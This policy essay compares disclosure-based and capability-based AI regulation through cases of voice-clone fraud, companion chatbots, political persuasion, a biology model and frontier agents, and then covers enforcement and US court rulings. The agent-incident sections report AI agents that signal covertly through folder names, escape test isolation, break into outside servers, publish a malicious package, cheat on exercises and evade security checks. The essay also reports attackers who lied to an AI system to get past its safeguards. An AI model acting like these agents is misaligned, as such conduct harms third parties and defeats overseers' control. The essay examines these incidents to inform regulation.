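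Perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, on a different scale. It therefore has an advantage over training compute, because it reflects how well the training worked. If a company finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, a threshold based on training compute would miss the improvement, but one based on perplexity would not. Measuring perplexity also takes few resources, and evaluators don't have to invent new hacking challenges every few months.

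Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and pioneer of scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

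Kaplan's objections fit what is known about training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable this way, and its official perplexity score would hardly change. The test would also be easy to game, because the company would want a bad score and could get one by leaving some kinds of text out of the training data or adjusting the finished model to predict the test passages less well. Even honest companies would need to agree on the test text and on how to calculate the score, since models divide text into tokens differently.

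A comparison with human ability would be awkward too. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even relatively small language models of the time. Those models couldn't do most office jobs, let alone run a cyberattack. A limit would therefore have to be set somewhere beyond human performance, and regulators couldn't tell from perplexity where the danger starts.

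Perplexity might still work as a second filter alongside training compute, before the more expensive tests for particular abilities. It could catch an efficiently trained model that falls below the compute threshold, but it would not reliably catch one whose most dangerous skills come from reinforcement learning. Regulators would still have to test for those skills directly.

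## Which harms does each approach catch, and which does it miss?

A law prevents harm only if its trigger covers the harmful case and the duty it imposes changes what happens. Both kinds of rule often meet only one of these conditions. Seven cases, some real and some hypothetical, show where each kind helps and who has to do the work.

### A scam call in a cloned voice

A fraudster uses a laptop, a clip from social media and a small open-weight speech model to clone the voice of a woman's grandson. The fraudster then calls the woman in that voice, crying and asking for $9,000 to pay bail.

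The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, calls this a "distress" scam and puts losses to such scams at more than $5 million in 2025. That is a small part of the $893 million lost across 22,364 complaints mentioning AI. Investment scams, some of which used AI-generated videos of celebrities or executives, accounted for about 70% of those losses. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-linked scams in which criminals posed as an executive or supplier, sometimes using a cloned voice, to redirect a payment. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million.

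These figures are rough because many victims never complain, and some who do may not know that the voice was a clone. The FBI notes that investment scams overall cost more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the larger total doesn't prove it, since many investment scams need no AI. Some distress callers also imitate a crying teenager themselves, without cloning a voice. The figures show that AI-linked fraud is large, but not how much of it depends on cloned voices.

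Several presentation-based rules could apply to the call. In the United States, the caller needs the woman's consent to use an artificial voice. In the EU, someone who makes a living this way is arguably a professional deployer, so Article 50(4) would require him to tell her that the voice is fake, which he won't do. The company that made the speech model could add a hidden mark to the audio, but the woman has no way to detect it during a phone call.

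Capability-based rules don't come close to covering the model. Suppose it has 500 million parameters and its developer trained it on a trillion tokens of audio:

6 × (5 × 10^8) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

This model is about 3,300 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a large part of the AI industry.

The most useful duty in this case may be a required delay on unusual bank transfers, which would probably protect more grandparents than a labeling rule would. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the voice on the phone was real. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents of online fraud and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. A delay wouldn't help a victim who pays in cash or gift cards.

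### A teenager attached to a companion

Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers use a companion chatbot at least a few times a month. A company can build one on a small model, because a warm manner and a good memory for personal details don't require frontier ability.

Two lawsuits each allege that a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide. In one, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion service, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on its characters, that they had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the company had released the product without adequate safeguards for children. Character.AI contested the suit but agreed in January 2026 to settle it, so no court decided whether the chatbot played a part in his death.

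Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They say it then discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

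A notice saying "this is an AI" would probably have made little difference to either boy. Character.AI already told users that its characters' statements were made up, and The New York Times reported that Sewell knew he was talking to an AI. The Raines' main allegations don't depend on Adam having believed that ChatGPT was a person.

Companion laws contain other duties that come closer to the alleged harm. The basic one is to refer suicidal users to help, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, ChatGPT did this repeatedly with Adam, so a company could comply while the danger grew. Oregon addresses that problem by requiring further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. New York's ban on encouraging a child to keep conversations secret or withdraw from other people covers what the Raines say ChatGPT did. Nobody can say whether either rule would have saved Adam, but both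 apply to how a chatbot treats a user who knows it is an AI.

These duties apply to operators regardless of model size, although the narrower companion laws might not cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The laws do little if a teenager downloads an open-weight companion and runs it at home, because no operator can monitor the conversation or be held responsible for it.

Capability-based rules do not cover a companion built on a small model. The EU's rules probably would cover GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But the provider's duties under those rules concern risks on the scale of weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If a similar death happened in the EU today, the provider might have to report it as a serious incident. The reporting duty could help regulators protect other children, but it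 does not require the provider to design a safer companion.

### Political persuasion by a labeled chatbot

Suppose a campaign group puts a chatbot on its website to argue for lower fuel taxes. It labels the chatbot clearly as an AI, so it complies with every disclosure law.

Labeling a chatbot as an AI doesn't prevent it from changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, talked with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The consent form told them they might be talking to an AI. Conversations with GPT-4o were still 41% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of their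 effect remained a month later. Since everyone saw the same form, the study can't show whether an undisclosed AI would have been more persuasive.

A model's size affected how persuasive it was, but less than how developers trained it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much adds 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial training run. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

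The most important result for compute thresholds is that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, matched the persuasive effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that had used about 50 times as much compute. Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a thirteenth of the EU's threshold. At each turn of the conversation, it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would persuade the person most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

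Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that very small models can be tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because a second, large model, a version of GPT-4o, chose the small model's replies. When the researchers instead trained small and large Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, without the second model, they found no significant gain. A campaign could probably use an open-weight model to choose the replies, since several are now much stronger than GPT-4o was, but the study didn't test that.

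The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce more false ones. In the most persuasive conversations, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. A rule against false claims might therefore give voters better information without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

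So the campaign group can meet its duty to disclose and carry on. Among capability-based rules, the EU's code of practice asks companies with the largest models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but Llama-3.1-8B is far too small to qualify. California's and New York's frontier laws address mass casualties and huge financial losses, so they don't cover a swayed vote.

How much this matters depends on whether voters will talk to such a chatbot. The participants were paid and chatted for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would do this voluntarily. If many did, existing rules on campaign spending and sponsorship might be more useful than another AI label.

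### A frontier model that helps an attacker

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers worked for a group backed by the Chinese state, went after about 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running authorized tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of decision points.

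Disclosure laws do not help here, because the hackers knew they were using an AI and their victims were not talking to anyone. The hackers did lie to the model about who they were, but no presentation-based rule covers people who lie to an AI.

Capability-based rules exist for this kind of harm. The attack depended on an ability that few systems had at the time, and the developer, Anthropic, was in the best position to stop it because it could see patterns across many accounts, close the ones involved and warn the targets. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, so a less careful company would have to take similar precautions.

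California's SB 53 fits this campaign less well. The hackers made the important decisions themselves, and a state-backed group could steal a lot of confidential data without causing harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic.

Biological weapons make the strongest case for regulating AI by what it can do. Very few people know how to make one, so a model that could guide an amateur through the process would remove one of the main obstacles. The evidence comes mostly from trials like Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4, and a better written plan is still far from a working weapon. But the possible harm is so large that it makes sense to have developers test for this ability and filter dangerous requests before anyone knows how often an attack would succeed.

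The developer's safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. An attacker who can't get past them may switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind and has no filters. The duty then mostly gives defenders time to fix their software or prepare treatments. That time is still valuable, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

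### Agents that break into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without any human telling them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had switched off its usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately and offline began to cooperate by leaving each other messages in folder names on a shared server. They then used flaws in that server to reach the internet and looked for answers to their exercises on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

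OpenAI found in its technical investigation that, over the next few days, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of the activity came from exercises that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked the method, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

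Anthropic found similar incidents when it looked through its own records. It disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and discovered a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords or keys leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

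The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to what had gone wrong. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this, but later concluded that the model had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers edited the record to make the danger clearer, the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack the company.

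Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Useful agents often need internet access, so somebody has to make sure they behave well when they have it.

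None of this harm came from mistaking a machine for a human, and labeling the PyPI package as AI-written would not have made it less malicious. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident and found that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

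Capability-based rules fit these incidents better, because the models were among the most capable in existence and their developers controlled the tests. But requiring dangerous-capability evaluations would not have prevented the incidents, which happened during such evaluations. It might even lead to more, since it gives companies another reason to run powerful models without safeguards. A law that requires these evaluations should also require secure places to run them.

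High ability was also only part of the cause. In Anthropic's replica of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A regulator can learn from a hacking score whether a model can break into a company, but not how readily it will do so when it gets stuck. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how reckless Mythos 5 could be.

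Reporting duties could at least ensure that regulators hear of such incidents, if they are worded to cover them. SB 53 requires reports mainly when an incident causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, which these did not. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test that wasn't designed to make them escape, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this provision applies. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's system.

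Capability-based laws also generally place duties only on developers, and not on contractors such as the outside partner that built all four exercises in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic now sets security requirements for its partners, but if a developer doesn't, its contractors may have none to meet.

### A specialized biology model

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released a model called Evo 2 in 2025. It learned from DNA instead of human language, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA:

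6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a forty-fifth of the American one. Many protein-design tools took far less computing power to train.

Small biology models can design whole viral genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses are harmless to people and might treat infections that antibiotics can't. But other biological designs could be dangerous, so the institute excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data.

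Presentation-based rules are irrelevant to a program that writes DNA, because no one is likely to mistake it for a person. The capability-based rules in force don't apply either. SB 53, the EU's rules on systemic risk and the European Commission's power to designate individual models are limited to general-purpose models, so lowering the thresholds would not bring in a model that only handles DNA, however dangerous it might be.

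President Biden's 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for biology models, and Evo 2 used about 22 times that amount. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. Even the lower threshold would have missed the smallest design tools, so testing what a model can design might work better than measuring its compute.

Developers may also be the wrong people to regulate. Many of these models come from university laboratories and nonprofits, which often publish the parameters and have little money for compliance. A demanding rule could slow vaccine research while leaving existing copies in circulation. However, a dangerous design is harmless until somebody makes it, and most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order against known threats.

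That check also needs to be updated as AI improves. Microsoft researchers reported in Science in October 2025 that open-source design tools could rewrite known toxins so that the companies' screening software missed many of them. They then worked with the industry on an update that caught most of the rewritten versions. Mandatory screening would cover a dangerous order whether the design came from Evo 2, a general chatbot or a skilled biologist working without AI.

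Specialized models are probably less useful to amateurs than a general chatbot, because they don't explain laboratory work and take some expertise to run. They mostly extend what experts can already do. This makes the gap in coverage less urgent, but a capability-based system that ignores these models still uses a model's generality as a measure of its biological danger.

### A powerful model that never leaves the company

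OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it never intended to release the model. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was also for internal use only. Outsiders may not know that such models exist.

Presentation-based rules have no role unless the model starts contacting people outside the company. The staff already know that it is an AI, so they would learn nothing from a notice.

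Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers the model. The Next Web reports that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk begin once a company places a model on the market, which would leave out the model that drove the attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. She notes that the question matters particularly if AI systems begin to create new versions of themselves, since much of that work would happen inside the companies.

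Recital 97 of the Act treats a company's own model as being on the market once the company builds it into a product that it offers. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If a company uses an internal model every day to write the software and training data for its next chatbot, a regulator could reasonably call that use essential to the product. That would be harder to argue for an experimental model that only takes hacking tests, especially as the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. On the current text, The Next Web's reading seems stronger for the model in the Hugging Face incident, and Andrš's seems stronger for models that a company relies on to make what it sells.

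California's SB 53 is clearer because it applies once a developer starts training a large enough model, whether or not the developer plans to release it. The largest developers must cover internal use in their safety plans, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. However, a developer has to publish a report on a particular model only when releasing it. The state therefore learns something about internal models, but each developer decides how much protection is enough.

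Theft is another reason to regulate internal models before they are released. A stolen internal model may be more capable than anything on sale, and it probably lacks the filters the company would have added for the public. The EU's duty to secure a model may not apply until later.

### The pattern across the cases

Presentation-based rules can reduce harms that depend on what a person believes or feels, regardless of the model's size. For harms that depend on a rare ability, capability-based rules can help whether or not the model seems human. Both approaches miss a specialized biology model because it doesn't act human and isn't general-purpose. In practice, they also miss an AI companion that a teenager runs at home, and in the EU they may miss a model used only internally.

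In other cases, a rule applies but does little to prevent harm. The fraudster ignores the duty to label, the campaign group complies but remains just as persuasive, and the teenager already knows the information in the notice. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show the same weakness in capability-based rules, since they happened even though the companies were already doing the tests that such rules require.

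A duty works best when it falls on someone who can control the harm and has a reason to obey. That is often the operator of a chatbot or the developer of a frontier model. But for fraud it may be a bank, and for biological design it may be a DNA supplier. Rules triggered by how an AI system presents itself or what it can do would not identify either of them.

| Case | Presentation-based rules | Capability-based rules | Who would bear the most useful duty |
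|---|---|---|---|
| Scam call in a cloned voice | Often apply, but the fraudster ignores them | Don't apply | Banks and other payment companies |
| Teenager attached to a companion | Usually apply; notices do little, limits on conduct may help | Don't apply to a small model; do little about a large one | The chatbot's operator |
| Labeled political chatbot | Apply, but a label does little to reduce persuasion | Don't apply to a small model; the EU's may apply to a large one | The campaign that uses it |
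| Frontier model that helps an attacker | Don't help | Apply in the EU and may reduce the harm; SB 53 has a narrower definition | The developer |
| Agents that break into outside systems | Don't help | Likely to apply to released models, but testing alone doesn't prevent the harm | The developer and its testing partners |
| Specialized biology model | Don't apply | Don't apply, whatever the compute threshold | DNA suppliers, and perhaps the developer |
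| Model used only inside its developer | Don't help | Apply in California with modest duties; disputed in the EU | The developer |

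## Can each kind of rule be enforced and defended in court?

Regulators can usually prove violations of presentation-based rules more easily, because anyone who uses a chatbot can see what it does. But these rules often control what people may or must say, so American courts are more likely to strike them down. With capability-based rules, the developer holds most of the evidence, and free-speech problems arise mainly when a law makes the developer publish something.

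### What a regulator has to prove

| Duty | What a regulator has to show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a chatbot is AI | The notice was missing or unclear | On the user's screen |
| Keep a chatbot from manipulating children | The chatbot did it, perhaps only rarely | In transcripts, mostly held by the operator |
| Label a deepfake | The content is fake, and who made it | Often with an anonymous user |
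| Report a model above a compute threshold | How much compute the training used | In the developer's or cloud company's records |
| Follow a published safety framework | What the company tested and did | Inside the developer |

An investigator can prove that a notice is missing by opening the chatbot and taking a screenshot. Some presentation-based rules require more evidence. Under California's 2018 bot law, the state has to show that whoever used the bot meant to deceive people, which probably means obtaining internal emails.

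Rules on a chatbot's conduct take more testing to enforce because its replies vary. Suppose a chatbot gives children a prohibited reply in one conversation out of 1,000. An investigator would need to run about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). Software could run that many, but investigators might get evidence sooner from a parent who saved a transcript.

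The maker of a deepfake can be much harder to find. The public learned who was behind the January 2024 robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice after a magician told NBC News that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the recording. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. A company that runs an image generator has a better chance of identifying its users, because they have accounts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has begun suing users it accuses of evading its safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

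Regulators enforcing compute thresholds depend on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. This matters little for the largest models, since regulators can tell that a model is 50 times over the threshold without an exact count. It matters more for models that are just below the threshold or that regulators don't know about.

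Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and they miss developers that own their data centers. Software that examines power and network use has identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to hide. If 100 out of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training, software that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 training jobs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A regulator could use a flag as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of them were in use.

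Proving that a developer broke its own safety framework is harder still, because the state has to know what the company tested and what it did about the results. SB 53 doesn't set up a body to inspect models, but it protects employees who report serious dangers, so a case in California may be most likely to come from a whistleblower.

### American enforcement so far

American regulators have little enforcement record yet under the new chatbot laws. The Business Council said in its May memo that New York's attorney general had not yet had an opportunity to enforce the state's first companion law, then six months old. California's bot law has been in force since 2019 without any widely reported enforcement action by the state.

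Older and broader laws have produced more cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its general consumer protection law. The FTC said in April 2025 that it had brought five cases in the first year of its impersonation rule, some against student-loan schemes that claimed ties to the Education Department.

Families have also brought their own lawsuits. Wrongful death remains the main kind of product liability claim against generative AI companies, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*, but people have recently begun to bring product liability claims over deepfakes and intimate images too. These suits can compensate a family and force a company to hand over documents, but a private settlement leaves no ruling for other companies to follow.

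The summer's agent break-ins have also led to action under general law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on October 14. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### The European Commission's first cases

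The Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If about 70 models are now above the EU's threshold, the unit has about one person for every two models. Many of those models are old and need little attention, but a single frontier developer can assign far more people to its defense than the whole unit has.

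The Commission has less experience with the rules on chatbots and deepfakes. National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the Commission is responsible for some AI systems. Its procedural rules for those cases were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommended better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

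Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The office asked about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found those documents insufficient.

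Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has so far not found that either company broke the law.

The companies' best defense may be the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market, since these incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." A Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't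 enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should regulate such tests, but it doesn't fit the Act's wording well. The exclusion depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, not on where the model does damage. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the test became real-world testing when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to reach those servers.

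The Commission has a better case against any model that was already on sale. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the break-out along with a second model, so the outcome may depend partly on when each model went on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies win on all these points, the EU will have to amend the exclusion before it can punish a future escape from a pre-release test.

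### How American courts review laws on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It protects companies as well as people, and it limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI describes three standards of review for laws that compel speech, and the outcome of a case often depends on which standard the court applies.

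Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that regulate speech because of its content, such as a ban on fake videos of politicians. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than it has to, and few laws survive this test. Courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. Under that test, the government must show that it has a substantial interest and that the law directly serves that interest without going much further than necessary.

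The most lenient standard of review comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. A state can generally require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

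A notice that a shop's sales assistant is an AI should pass that test easily because it is true, short and about the service on offer. The election half of California's bot law is harder to defend, because arguing about a candidate isn't commercial speech and Americans have a right to do it anonymously. The law's requirement of an intent to deceive may help that half survive a court challenge.

Other notices go beyond facts. SB 243 makes operators remind minors to take a break, which is advice, and warn everyone that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is a judgment that a company might dispute. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued over a New York law that requires social media services to show warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice compares the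 New York law to a Colorado law that a court has blocked. If NetChoice wins, requiring the notice "this is an AI" will probably remain legally safe, but operators will have a better argument against health warnings.

### Rulings on deepfake laws

Courts have been hardest on laws against election deepfakes. California's AB 2839 banned certain realistic fake images, audio and video likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or undermine confidence in an election, and let anyone who received them sue. It allowed parody only with a label. The political parodist Christopher Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist challenged the law.

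In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a California law on election deepfakes in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny for three reasons. The law singled out speech about elections. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also let candidates and broadcasters post labeled fakes that other people could not post at all.

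California compared AB 2839 to laws against fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie or suffer an injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but held that the law restricted more speech than necessary and was too vague. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California could not say whether his video broke the law.

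AB 2839's label requirement for parody didn't make the law defensible in court, because the requirement was itself compelled speech. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) describes the law as both censoring and compelling speech. A label that helps a customer choose a product can ruin a parody, which often works by seeming real for a moment.

Mendez had also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That ruling was based on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

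A 2026 Montana case had a similar result. A political committee used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs in its flyers. Three candidates complained, and the committee sued. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that on September 16 a federal judge found that the state's election deepfake law probably fails strict scrutiny. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

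Laws on intimate images should be easier to defend, because the harm is more concrete and the images add little to public debate. But in July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The ban covers businesses that let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph didn't show them. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues.

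That order isn't a final ruling, but companies that sell image generators aren't the only ones who object to the law. In *strict scrutiny* (Masnick and Gellis), a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemns nudification apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad." xAI says its image tool has rigorous protections against such images. The EU's ban includes a test of whether a general tool's safeguards are adequate, and an American law with a similar test would probably be easier to defend.

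### New York's list of prohibited features

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged New York's chatbot law, S9051B, in court. An opponent would probably argue that it regulates speech by content, since it forbids a chatbot to offer minors an opinion or make an emotional appeal. The Business Council objected that a chatbot could announce "I am an AI" in every exchange and still break the law. *Zauderer*, which concerns required disclosures, is little help to the state because the law bans statements as well as requiring a notice.

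New York could reply that a chatbot's output isn't anyone's speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. The state could also argue that it is regulating a product's design, as it might with a toy. That argument is more convincing for a rule against features that put engagement ahead of safety than for a ban on opinions.

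Protecting children is a compelling interest, but a law that does so can still be unconstitutional. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because children have free-speech rights too. States have much more freedom to keep sexual material from children. New York's bans on sexual content and on encouraging suicide are therefore the easiest to defend, and its bans on flattery and opinions are the hardest.

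The law's age checks raise a separate problem, because adults have to pass one before they can use the full chatbot. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That law kept children from material they had no right to see, and New York would need to explain why a chatbot's opinion about an essay should be restricted on the same grounds.

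### Published safety frameworks

A law that requires developers to test a model or protect it from theft mostly regulates conduct, so it raises fewer free-speech problems. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish documents, and Lawfare points out that such requirements trigger First Amendment scrutiny.

The main test case is xAI's challenge to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that he reviewed it more closely than courts usually review disclosure rules and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's argument that transparency for the public is an important governmental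 interest.

xAI wants the court to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. In a separate commentary, the Institute for Law & AI warns that this would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with disclosure rules in fields such as finance. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar worries among legal experts. Chatbot notices would be safer even under xAI's narrower rule, at least where they prevent a customer from being deceived.

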